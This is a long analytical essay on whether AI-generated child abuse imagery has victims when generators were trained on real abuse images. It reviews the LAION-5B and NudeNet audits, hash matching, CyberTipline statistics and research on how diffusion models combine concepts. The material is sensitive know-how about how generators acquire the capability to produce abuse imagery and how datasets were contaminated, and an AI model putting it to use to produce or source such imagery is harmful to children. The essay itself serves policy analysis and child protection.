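# Is AI-generated child abuse imagery victimless if the model learned from real abuse?

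## What the victimless claim says and how image generators learn

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a person under 18. When such material consisted only of unedited photographs, every item recorded a crime against a particular child. Now some of the realistic CSAM in circulation is made with image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture, and shows a child who does not exist. People disagree about whether such a picture has a victim.

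Octavia Sheepshanks, who researches AI-generated CSAM, says people typically express disgust at it and then wonder whether the pictures might spare real children. Her article in The Critic, *Artificially Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material is not a victimless crime* (2024), quotes some viewers' comments on a BBC interview she gave in 2023. The libertarian writer Thomas Knapp went further after Europol announced 25 arrests over fully generated images. In The Garrison Center's *When Prosecuting Imaginary Crime Promotes Real Crime*, he asked whether imaginary characters can be minors. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) found that outright advocacy of the victimless claim is rare in peer-reviewed work, though people express and debate versions of it on some web forums. They add, from anecdote, that some technology firms treat fictional minors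 as a lower priority for their safety teams.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of CSAM, takes the opposing view in its policy note *Briefly*. NCMEC wants the same prohibitions for synthetic and photographic material, partly because a generator may have learned from photographs of real abuse.

The amount of AI-generated abuse imagery is growing. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a page from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that assesses reports of abuse imagery, lists 491 reports of realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. Through those reports, the foundation's analysts found 8,029 criminal images and videos. The foundation cautions that its video count depends partly on where its analysts look.

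### Three kinds of generated image

"AI-generated CSAM" covers three kinds of image, and an argument that works for one may fail for the others. A wholly synthetic image depicts no identifiable real child. A likeness image places a real, recognisable child in a sexual scene that never took place. An altered abuse image is made by editing an existing record of a real child's abuse.

Images that use a real child's likeness and altered images of real abuse both have victims. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 84 per cent of teenagers and young adults recognised that fake nude images harm the people in them. New versions of old abuse images prolong the exploitation of survivors after the abuse has ended. The dispute over victimless imagery therefore concerns only wholly synthetic images.

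People often cannot tell by looking whether a picture is fully synthetic, partly synthetic or photographic. NCMEC lists the difficulty of reliably separating the three among the main problems for investigators, and the IWF describes AI imagery as often made from real victims. Even a sound defence of fully synthetic images would therefore cover an unknown share of what police and hotlines find.

A United Nations institute's report, *Generative AI*, defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as any representation of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity. A wholly synthetic image of such activity meets that definition, so calling an image CSAM does not settle whether it has a victim.

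### How a generator learns from pictures

Most current image generators are diffusion models. The best-known open example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022. Developers train these models on billions of captioned pictures. In an explainer, the law firm Cravath gives the example of a photograph of a green apple with the text "a granny smith apple". A component called the text encoder turns the caption into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

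In the main part of training, software compresses a picture into a smaller numerical form and adds a random amount of noise, something like static on a television screen. The model receives the noisy version and the caption and predicts the noise. The training program measures the error and adjusts the model so that its next prediction will be slightly better. This account follows a technical description agreed on by the parties to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a copyright case that the English High Court decided in November 2025. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman reprints the description in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

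What the program adjusts are the weights, the numbers inside the formula that turns an input into a prediction. The early versions of Stable Diffusion have about 860 million of them. For each weight the program works out a gradient, meaning how much the error would change if that weight changed. It does this for a small group of pictures at a time, called a batch, and then applies a simple rule:

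new weight = old weight − step size × average gradient over the batch

A single picture has little effect on the model's weights. Its gradient is combined with those of the other pictures in the batch, and unless the data contain duplicates, the program doesn't use the picture again until it has gone through the whole collection. The weights change most where the gradients of many pictures point the same way, so a model learns what apples have in common far more readily than the marks on one particular apple.

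To produce a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, using the user's text to guide each step. It does not access any training pictures during this process.

A model's weights don't normally contain its training pictures. Thomas Brox, an expert witness in the Getty case, compared the pictures in LAION-5B, the collection behind Stable Diffusion, with the weights of the model's first versions. The pictures take up around 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, some 64,000 times smaller. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion entries. Even if the developers used only half of them, the weights would have room for little more than one byte per picture, about the size of one letter of plain text. Justice Joanna Smith accepted the unchallenged evidence and held that the weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy.

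However, image generators can reproduce a pattern in recognisable form if it recurs across many training pictures. According to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, the judge also found that the first versions of Stable Diffusion frequently produced watermarks like those on Getty's photographs.

The ruling is also narrower than it may seem. Stability's developers did copy pictures to train on them, and the judge held only that this copying did not make the finished model a copy. With abuse images, the copying is harder to set aside, because somebody held the picture on a disk, knowingly or not. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty appealed and was due to ask the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability liable.

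### Datasets that consist of links

LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, is an enormous table of picture addresses and captions, and does not contain the pictures themselves. It also includes some estimates, such as how likely each picture is to be pornographic. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, led the 2023 audit that found abuse images through LAION-5B's links. He explained how the dataset was built in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The compilers took picture addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. Software then discarded pairs whose text and picture plainly did not match.

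To train a model on LAION-5B, a developer runs a program that fetches the pictures from those addresses. LAION itself handed out no images, so each developer assembled a private collection. These collections can differ because web addresses go dead and because developers choose which part of the list to use and which filters to apply. About 30 per cent of the addresses that Thiel's team checked no longer worked. A later audit can therefore miss pictures that a model did train on, or find pictures that a particular developer had filtered out.

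### How hash matching finds known images

Nobody can search billions of pictures for abuse by eye, and most people are legally barred from trying. Investigators rely mainly on hash matching. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file and that can be used to identify the file. Child-protection bodies such as NCMEC keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check a file against a list without looking at the picture.

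An exact, or cryptographic, hash is a fingerprint that matches only identical files. A perceptual hash, such as the one in Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, is based on how the picture looks, so it tolerates small differences but occasionally produces a false match. Thiel's team therefore sent its PhotoDNA matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images and could confirm the matches.

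Both sorts find only known images. If no child-protection body has seen a photograph, its fingerprint isn't on any list and the search misses it. A match is therefore strong evidence that a collection contains abuse images, but finding no matches is only weak evidence that it contains none. Classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse, can flag new material, but a person still has to check the results.

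### The victimless argument

In numbered form the argument runs:

1. The image shows no real child.
2. Nobody abused a child in order to make it.
3. Making and using it harms nobody else.

Therefore the image has no victim.

The claim that the image shows no real child is true by definition of any wholly synthetic image. The claim that nobody abused a child in order to make it can be read two ways. Read literally, it is true even if the generator learned from a photograph of abuse, because the abuser acted years earlier and for reasons unrelated to software. If it means that no abuse contributed to the image in any way, training on that photograph might make it false.

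The victimless argument depends mostly on the claim that the image harms nobody else, because that claim covers everyone. It would have to hold for children whom offenders groom with such pictures and for children who wait longer for rescue while police examine synthetic ones. Neither harm requires abuse images in the training data. When the United States Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it wrote that the law prohibited speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court did not deny that harm might follow, but it called the causal link "contingent and indirect", as Malamuth and Huppin quote in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change*.

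Defenders often also claim that the availability of synthetic images would reduce the abuse of real children. Sheepshanks calls this the substitute hypothesis. Knapp says it is probably true but gives no data. It is separate from the victimless argument, because whether an image has a victim doesn't settle whether it prevents other abuse.

### The training-data argument

Replies that point to grooming or later offences depend on predictions about what people will do, while the training-data argument concerns abuse that has already happened. If it succeeds, it applies even to a picture whose maker never showed it to anyone and never went near a child.

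Its supporters state it with varying confidence. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Is Not a ‘Victimless Crime’* attributes the endless supply of images to datasets containing real CSAM, without qualification. NCMEC writes only that a tool "might have been" trained on such material. The IWF describes the imagery as often drawing on real children, either in the picture itself or indirectly through training data, a wording that takes in ordinary photographs of children as well as abuse images. Ó Ciardha and colleagues count the use of CSAM in training among the ways in which a synthetic image can victimise real children. Each of these statements compresses several steps into a sentence. Spelled out, there are four:

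1. Presence: abuse images were in the training data.
2. Dependence: the model's abilities, or its outputs, depend on those images.
3. Wrong: using the images for training wronged the children in them.
4. Transfer: the generated image shares in that wrong.

Therefore even a wholly synthetic image has victims.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent. But the argument's failure would not prove the victimless claim, because the harms that require no abuse images in training would remain.

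Whether real abuse images were in the training data has to be established separately for each model. Checking every picture in a complete record of that data could rule it out, but a clean result from hash matching would not. Outsiders cannot confirm or refute it for models whose developers keep their data secret. Thiel suspected that other generators have the problem to varying degrees, but he could confirm it for LAION-5B only because LAION had published its list of images. Other people can also continue to train a released model on their own pictures, so a modified version may have been trained on abuse images even if the original was not.

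A model can depend on training data in a stronger or a weaker sense. Capability dependence means that the model could not do a kind of thing, or would do it worse, without those data. Output dependence means that one particular output would have been different. The test for both is the counterfactual model, the one that the same training process would have produced without those data. If it could produce the same kind of imagery equally well, capability dependence would be false. Thiel himself cites a rival explanation for the ability, composition, which is a model's capacity to combine concepts that it saw only separately. Output dependence is harder to refute, because removing almost any data shifts the weights a little, but it also proves less, because a few altered pixels are a weak basis for calling someone a victim.

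No experiment can settle whether training an image generator on a picture of abuse wrongs the child in it. An opponent of the training-data argument would have to list the reasons why keeping or sharing such a picture wrongs the child, for example that strangers look at it, and show that none of them applies when a program processes the picture among billions with nobody watching. A supporter needs only one reason that does apply, and the obvious candidate is the lack of any consent. The victimless claim is about harm, however, while the training-data argument is about wrong, and a developer can arguably wrong a child who never finds out and never suffers for it. A defender of the victimless claim could accept that the child was wronged but deny any harm, and would then have to explain why only harm makes someone a victim.

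The wrong of training a model on real abuse images would not pass to anyone or anything else if it stayed with the people who collected the data and trained the model. The person who types a request may not know what the training data contained. Anyone who argues that the wrong does pass on has to say whether it passes to the picture, the person who made it or the company that distributes the model, and whether each output carries all of it or a tiny fraction.

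## What audits found in training data

People often treat the first premise, presence, as settled once someone finds abuse images through a dataset of links, but that conclusion runs four separate facts together:

- The dataset lists the image's web address.
- A developer downloaded the image from that address.
- A developer trained a model on the downloaded image.
- The image is still online when an auditor checks.

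A model learned from real abuse only if it was trained on images of that abuse. An auditor who works from a dataset's list of image addresses a year or more later can see what the list contains and test which addresses still work, but has to infer the downloading and training, which happened on other people's computers.

### How Stanford searched LAION-5B

The audit of LAION-5B began with a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had found an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In 2021, LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in the group's public chat that LAION had tried to remove illegal material but could not guarantee that all of it was gone. But Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform that hosted the dataset,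 wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM in it and had found none.

Thiel told Hendrix that his team's first sample of addresses, which came from the outside tip, also produced no matches. The team started a more systematic search in about September 2023 and published in December. Two searches failed before one succeeded, which is a good reason to distrust a small check that finds nothing.

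The team designed the audit so that none of its members looked at any abuse images. They started with the entries rated most likely to be pornographic in LAION's table and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched each picture and checked it for a match with known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then removed false matches and set aside pictures in which it could not judge the person's age. The team used the confirmed matches to help choose more entries to check.

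The team supplemented PhotoDNA with two other methods. It compared the exact hashes already in the dataset's table with a list that NCMEC made available, a check that worked even for dead web addresses. For pictures that matched no list, the team ran a classifier from Thorn in a temporary cloud environment and passed the addresses of the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.

PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking all 5.85 billion entries would have taken around 37 years. The team instead checked only hundreds of thousands of entries, choosing those most likely to be illegal. Because this was not a random sample, nobody can scale its results up proportionally to the whole dataset.

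### What the LAION-5B figures count

404 Media reported that the audit team suspected 3,226 dataset entries of leading to CSAM, and that outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 have been neither validated nor ruled out.

*Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset* (David, 2023), a story for The Verge, gave a third figure, "at least 1,679" illegal images. That figure is not in Stanford's summary of the audit or the report's abstract. It may come from a different version of the report, since its repository lists modifications on four days in the week after publication. The safer figures to cite are 1,008 for confirmed entries and 3,226 for suspected ones.

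All of these figures count entries, and the number of distinct pictures is smaller. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives details for one segment of the dataset, where 27 confirmed matches led the team to 2,773 further candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them. Those 88 entries contained only 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times. If the same ratio held everywhere, the 3,226 suspected entries would represent about 1,600 distinct pictures. The number of children is even harder to estimate, because several pictures may show the same child.

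The dead links push the estimate the other way. In that segment 819 of the 2,773 candidates had gone offline, or 29.5 per cent, which agrees with Thiel's figure of about 30 per cent for all the addresses his team checked. PhotoDNA cannot fetch a picture that is no longer there. Suppose that abuse images were as common behind the dead links as behind the working ones. The team would then have seen only 70 per cent of them, and the full number would be:

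3,226 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 4,600

This is 43 per cent more than the team found. The calculation is rough and could be too low or too high. Thiel expects abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures because hotlines work to get them removed, which would make the true number higher. However, the comparison of exact hashes did not need working links, so dividing the whole figure by 0.7 corrects too much for that part of the search. The 3,226 may also include pictures that are not CSAM. Dividing only the 1,008 confirmed entries by 0.7 gives 1,440.

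Thiel calls his result "inherently a significant undercount" in a passage that 404 Media quotes. Besides dead links, he blames incomplete hash lists, unreliable classifiers and his lack of access to LAION's original images. He told Hendrix his gut feeling, based more on experience than on calculation, was that the dataset held two to five times what his team found, which would be roughly 6,500 to 16,000 suspected entries.

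LAION (2024) reported its own search when it released a cleaned version of the dataset. The search used 16.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre, plus others from Thiel, and found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands.

LAION's result is good evidence that the number of links to images those organisations already knew was in the low thousands. It does not set an upper limit on all the abuse imagery in the dataset, because hash lists cover only known images. LAION also relied on exact hashes, which miss copies that a website has resized or recompressed. The 3,114 hashes Thiel supplied produced only 1,714 matches.

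LAION adds that most of the 2,236 links are probably dead. That matters a great deal for whether people could use the dataset to reach abuse images today, but little for the presence premise, which depends on whether the images were online when developers downloaded them.

By any of these estimates, abuse images made up a tiny share of the dataset. The confirmed entries are about one in 5.8 million, and even 16,000 would be about one in 360,000.

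### From a list of links to a trained model

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would "absolutely have CSAM" unless they had taken extraordinary measures. Downloading all of it was practical, since ten machines could do it in seven days, according to *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset. LAION's defence that it offered only links shifts the question of possession to whoever downloaded the images.

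Most developers used only part of the list, but choosing that part at random would almost certainly not have kept out abuse images. If a developer had picked one entry in a hundred at random, the selection would have included about ten of the 1,008 confirmed entries. The chance of picking none would have been 0.99 to the power of 1,008, or roughly 1 in 25,000. To avoid abuse images, a developer needed a filter that removed them.

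Thiel found that most of the matches were among the pictures that LAION's own software had rated as very probably pornographic, so a developer who left those out would have removed most of the known abuse images. He says that the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset that included this material. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered subset, and that another company, RunwayML, had released version 1.5. In that statement, Stability AI did not give a date for the filter or explain how strict it was. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) adds that Stability's researchers trained the earliest versions on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset that software had selected for how good the pictures looked. Selecting for looks may have removed some abuse images by accident, but it is not a safety measure.

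According to LAION, the 1,008 confirmed links were still live in December 2023, which supports Thiel's side. A picture that was online both when LAION's source archive recorded it and in late 2023 was very probably online when Stability's developers were downloading in 2022. Together with Thiel's account of the unfiltered data, this makes it very likely that the first versions of Stable Diffusion trained on some abuse images, though nobody outside Stability can say which ones.

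The Stanford Internet Observatory's publicity piece, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, presents the training as an established finding. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) more cautiously describes his aim as measuring how far such material may have played a role in training. He also warns that the number of images does not by itself show a drastic effect on what the models produce.

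People can easily apply a finding about one dataset to the wrong model, as the case of Google's Imagen shows. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) lists Imagen among the generators whose developers disclosed training on subsets of LAION-5B. Google told 404 Media that Imagen had never used LAION-5B. It said that the first research version, which it never released, used LAION-400M, an older and smaller dataset, and that later versions used no LAION data.

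CommonPool, which other researchers built from the same web archive a year after LAION-5B, also consists of links and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports more than two million downloads of CommonPool by July 2025. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) drew on CommonPool to build a new dataset of captioned pictures and ran its sample through PhotoDNA. It found 92 matches, a few of which may be false, and removed them from the new dataset, but this did not change the copies of CommonPool that people had already downloaded.

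### NudeNet

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published an audit of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult websites. Researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity. It had been available on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents since June 2019. The collection contains the pictures themselves rather than links to them, so anyone who downloaded it also downloaded any abuse images it contained.

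The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that its staff know or suspect to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful and abusive material, of minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. The centre combined image matching with manual review but did not search for abuse images it did not already know about, so this count is a minimum.

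NudeNet's rate of nearly 680 in 700,000 is about one in 1,000, well over a thousand times the share of suspected entries in LAION-5B. Much of the difference arises because NudeNet's compilers looked for sexual pictures, while LAION's took almost anything with a caption. The auditors could also examine NudeNet's files directly instead of relying on links that might be dead.

The centre found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Its staff reviewed 50 of these works. Thirteen had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier, so at least eight had done neither. The figure of 250 is therefore not a count of teams that held abuse images. The centre describes its review as non-exhaustive and does not say that it chose the 50 at random, so the review does not give a reliable estimate of how many of the other works used the dataset.

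NudeNet is the clearest public case of a model trained on abuse images, because its developers used a training collection that contained them. But NudeNet detects nudity and does not generate images, and the victimless claim is about image generators. The audit of NudeNet's training data therefore adds no evidence about image generators beyond what the LAION-5B audit found.

### Amazon's reports and how the press misread them

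American law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know of it. The reporting form has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it whether a user made an abuse image with an AI tool, a user asked a chatbot for one, or the company found old abuse photographs in data it had collected for training.

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline was that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. Amazon had submitted 380,000 of these reports, but the article did not explain what the company was reporting. A press release for a Senate bill soon cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

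In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* reported that Amazon had been scanning the data it gathered for its AI models and reporting anything that matched a database of known abuse images. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material (full text in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*) and that it had removed the pictures before training. Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78 per cent of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse imagery.

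Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies and NCMEC about such reports, at first took Amazon's matches to be real abuse images. She corrected this the next day. Amazon had deliberately made its matching over-inclusive, which its spokesperson said produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the reports involved no CSAM.

NCMEC could not sort the real matches from the false ones because, its staff told Pfefferkorn, Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. Amazon also did not say where the pictures came from. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had obtained the data from external sources and did not have those details. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that without that information her staff could neither trace the material nor get it taken down.

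In March 2026 NCMEC published a breakdown of its figures for the whole of 2025 in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). It counted more than 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI:

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering existing CSAM with AI tools, without prompts | more than 145,000 |
| AI link present, but its role unclear | more than 133,000 |
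| Users trying to generate CSAM from uploaded images and text prompts | more than 30,000 |
| CSAM in AI training data, from everyone except Amazon AI Services | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The categories below Amazon's total about 330,000, some 70,000 short of the remainder, and NCMEC does not explain the difference. Only the 1.1 million and the 12,000 relate to training data. The 12,000 may be more informative. McNulty told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had sent very few AI-related reports, but with enough detail to pass on to the police.

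The number of genuine matches among Amazon's 1.1 million reports depends on a false-positive rate that the company has not published. If nine in ten reports were false, 110,000 genuine matches would remain. If 99 in 100 were false, 11,000 would remain, close to the total from everyone else. Even the low figure would confirm that data gathered from outside sources commonly contains known abuse images, but it would not show that Amazon trained on them. If Amazon's account of removing the pictures is accurate, the presence premise is false for its models with respect to those images.

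In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* reported a comparison by Childlight, a child-safety research institute, between the 2025 figure and the 4,700 reports of 2023. The 400,000 figure roughly matches the 2025 total without Amazon's reports. It is a count of tips, and only a small part of it concerns training data.

### What outsiders can know about closed datasets

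The public findings for 2026 consist mostly of tip counts and companies' statements about themselves. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they scan their training data and have reported potential CSAM from it to NCMEC. Meta said it scans too, but would not say whether it had found anything. Anthropic said it searches its training data and has not reported any such material. Outsiders cannot check any of this. A company that reports finding material is not necessarily worse than one that reports none, since the two may differ in how thoroughly they searched or in what data they collected.

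Developers have also grown more reluctant to say what they train on. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, this is why it is hard to tell how far current image generators rely on LAION's datasets. When a developer discloses nothing, outsiders have to reason from similar cases. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* does this for DALL-E, whose training data OpenAI described as coming from the internet but never published. The LAION-5B and CommonPool checks both found known abuse images in data scraped from the internet, and Amazon says it did too. It is reasonable to expect such images in any large scraped collection that nobody has screened.

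The case is weaker for screened collections. Thiel believes that checking against hash lists while LAION-5B was being compiled would have removed every known abuse image. Abuse images missing from those lists would have stayed in. No audit has measured how many such images are in any company's data.

David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg that the past year had brought a big shift in the number of people asking for help cleaning datasets. If screening became common only around 2025, older generators are more likely than recent ones to have been trained on abuse images. People can still run the older models whose weights developers released.

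Some AI models are deliberately trained on abuse images. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, Internet Watch Foundation analysts report that they often see new imagery of well-known victims, and that images of real victims are often used to train AI models. Those models did learn from real abuse, but the new pictures of known victims also show real children, so they are not wholly synthetic.

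## Whether a model needs abuse images to produce new ones

An image generator trained on abuse images may not depend on them for its abilities. The training-data argument therefore has to establish its dependence premise, that the images made a difference. For a model as a whole, the relevant form of dependence is capability dependence, which covers two claims.

Abuse images are necessary for making new ones if a model trained the same way without them could not make any. They contribute if that model could still make new ones, but less often or less convincingly. For example, if a model succeeds at a task in 60 of 100 attempts and one trained without certain data succeeds in 55, those data contributed to the ability but were not necessary for it.

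People who say that a generator "learned from" real abuse rarely say whether it needed the abuse images to produce its output or whether they only contributed. Showing that it needed them would answer the objection that the model could have made the picture anyway. If the images only contributed, the objection keeps much of its force, and anyone who argues that the output has victims because of its training data has to explain how large a contribution makes the child in a training image a victim of the output.

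The direct test would be to train two models, one with abuse images and one without, and count how often each produces abuse imagery. Researchers cannot lawfully do this, so they experiment with harmless subject matter and draw conclusions about abuse imagery from the results.

### Combining what a model learned separately

The main reason to doubt that abuse images are necessary is composition, a model's ability to combine things it learned separately. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. A training set may contain pictures of peacocks and pictures of rice but none that shows both. The model learns to link each word to what the pictures labelled with it have in common, and a request that contains both words steers the removal of noise towards both. If this works, the model produces a picture of a peacock eating rice, although no training picture showed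 one.

How well a model draws combinations missing from its training data depends on what that data contains. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models from scratch on simple drawings, so they knew exactly which combinations each model had been trained on. A model trained on 11 of the 32 possible pairings of four shapes and eight colours drew the other pairings with the right shape 93 per cent of the time and the right colour 94.5 per cent of the time. When the training data included three-quarters of the pairings, both figures reached 100 per cent.

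When the researchers held the total number of drawings fixed, accuracy on unseen pairings rose as they included more kinds of pairing. Adding more drawings of the same pairings brought no consistent gain. Large web collections show common subjects in many settings, which is the kind of variety that helped composition in these experiments.

The models still failed at some combinations. A model that had to draw a given shape a set number of times got the shape right in only 10 per cent of unseen cases, even after training on three-quarters of the pairings. The models also rarely went far beyond the range of their data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw circles with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27.

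Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found a similar limit in scenes with several objects. As they withheld more pairings from training, the models' ability to produce the missing ones collapsed. Pairing colours with objects was easiest, counting was harder and placing objects in relation to one another was hardest. The decline also appeared in more realistic pictures. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) cautions that a gap remains between earlier small synthetic studies and real text-to-image models, which train on far messier data.

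In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out that the American definition of CSAM has two parts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual material may combine the two without having trained on any abuse images. In *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, Thorn also names two known routes to the ability: training on enough abuse images, or combining separate concepts in this way. Thorn considers removing abuse images from training data essential but "certainly not sufficient on its own".

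A model's training on abuse images may therefore not be the reason it can produce new ones. But the shape and counting experiments don't rule out that those images contribute, since they might improve a model where composition alone does badly. Nobody has published a measurement of how much.

### What the Stanford report concluded about influence

Thiel's report on LAION-5B, quoted by 404 Media, says the amount of abuse material in the dataset does not necessarily mean that it drastically influences what a model produces beyond the model's ability to combine the concepts of sexual activity and children. But Thiel wrote that "it likely does still exert influence". He added that repeated copies of one image are a particular problem because they reinforce images of specific victims.

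Thiel thus treats the ability to combine separate concepts as one the model has anyway, and the abuse images as probably adding to it. Press accounts tended to emphasize the images. Fortune (2023) reported that they were likely influencing the ability of AI tools to generate harmful outputs. 404 Media presented the idea that models combine separate concepts as the theory people had held "until now", and contrasted it with the finding that real abuse imagery was helping to train them. However, the same model can combine separate concepts and also learn from abuse images.

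The word "likely" also rests on reasoning rather than an experiment. Thiel and his team searched the dataset but did not train a second model without the abuse images for comparison. Every training picture adjusts the weights a little, so the abuse images must have done so too. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

Only about one entry in 5.8 million was a confirmed abuse image, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If a developer trained on the whole list in random batches of 1,000 pictures, about one batch in 5,800 would contain such an image, and that image would supply a thousandth of the batch's average gradient. This strongly supports Thiel's view that the effect need not have been drastic.

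The small share of confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, 1,008 out of 5.85 billion pictures, does not show that their effect was negligible, because most of the pictures have nothing to do with children. Creţu and colleagues estimate that about 7 per cent of the pictures in one much smaller web collection show a child. If the same share held for LAION-5B, it would list some 410 million pictures of children, and about one in 406,000 of those would be a confirmed abuse image. That fraction is still tiny, but it is 14 times the share among all the pictures. Unusual pictures also tend to produce larger errors in training, and so larger adjustments to the model, than pictures that resemble thousands of others. The count of 1,008 leaves out the abuse images that the audit missed.

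### How many pictures a model needs to imitate something

The absolute number of pictures may matter more than their share of the training collection. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) asked how many pictures of a person, or in an artist's style, the collection must contain before a generator can imitate either, a number they call the imitation threshold.

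The ideal experiment would train many models that differ only in how many pictures of one person are in their training data. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 pictures. Instead of training new models, they ran an observational study on three released versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public. They compared people and artists who appear often in those data with others who appear less often.

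The researchers drew up four lists of 400 names each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. They estimated the number of training pictures for each name by searching the captions and using software to check whether the pictures showed the person or style. On average, only 60 per cent did. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and used a program to score how closely these resembled the training pictures. Finally, they sorted the names from fewest training pictures to most and used a statistical method to find the point at which the scores jumped.

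| List | Versions 1.1 and 1.5 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

The researchers summarise these thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although the figures for classical styles are lower. The published version of the study, *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, 2025), gives 200 to 700. Fifteen people rated pictures of 40 celebrities to check the scoring program, and their ratings agreed closely with its scores.

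The method assumes that the names on a list are interchangeable, so that how well a model imitates a celebrity with 300 training pictures shows how well it would have imitated any other celebrity with 300. It also assumes that nothing else connected with the number of pictures explains the resemblance, and that the model learns equally from every picture of a person. The researchers' own data show that this last assumption does not always hold. They counted 706 pictures of one person, but only six showed her alone, and the models imitated her poorly.

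Miscounting can also make the threshold look lower than it is. The models imitated one actor well with what seemed to be only 172 pictures, fewer than the threshold. The researchers then found another 12,177 under a different spelling of her name.

The count of 1,008 confirmed abuse images exceeds the study's figure of 600, but does not show that the first versions of Stable Diffusion had enough of them to learn from. The 1,008 are entries in a list, some of them repeated copies, and the developers used only part of that list. More fundamentally, the study concerns particular people and styles. A celebrity's face occurs only in pictures of that celebrity, and captions tie it to a name, so a model that lacks those pictures has little else to learn the face from.

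A broad category has no single look or name, and its elements may appear in millions of other pictures. A model that can produce the category by combining those elements might need no examples of it at all. If the category is too varied for that to work, the model might need many more than 600 examples. Verma and colleagues do not claim that their thresholds apply even to other models or datasets.

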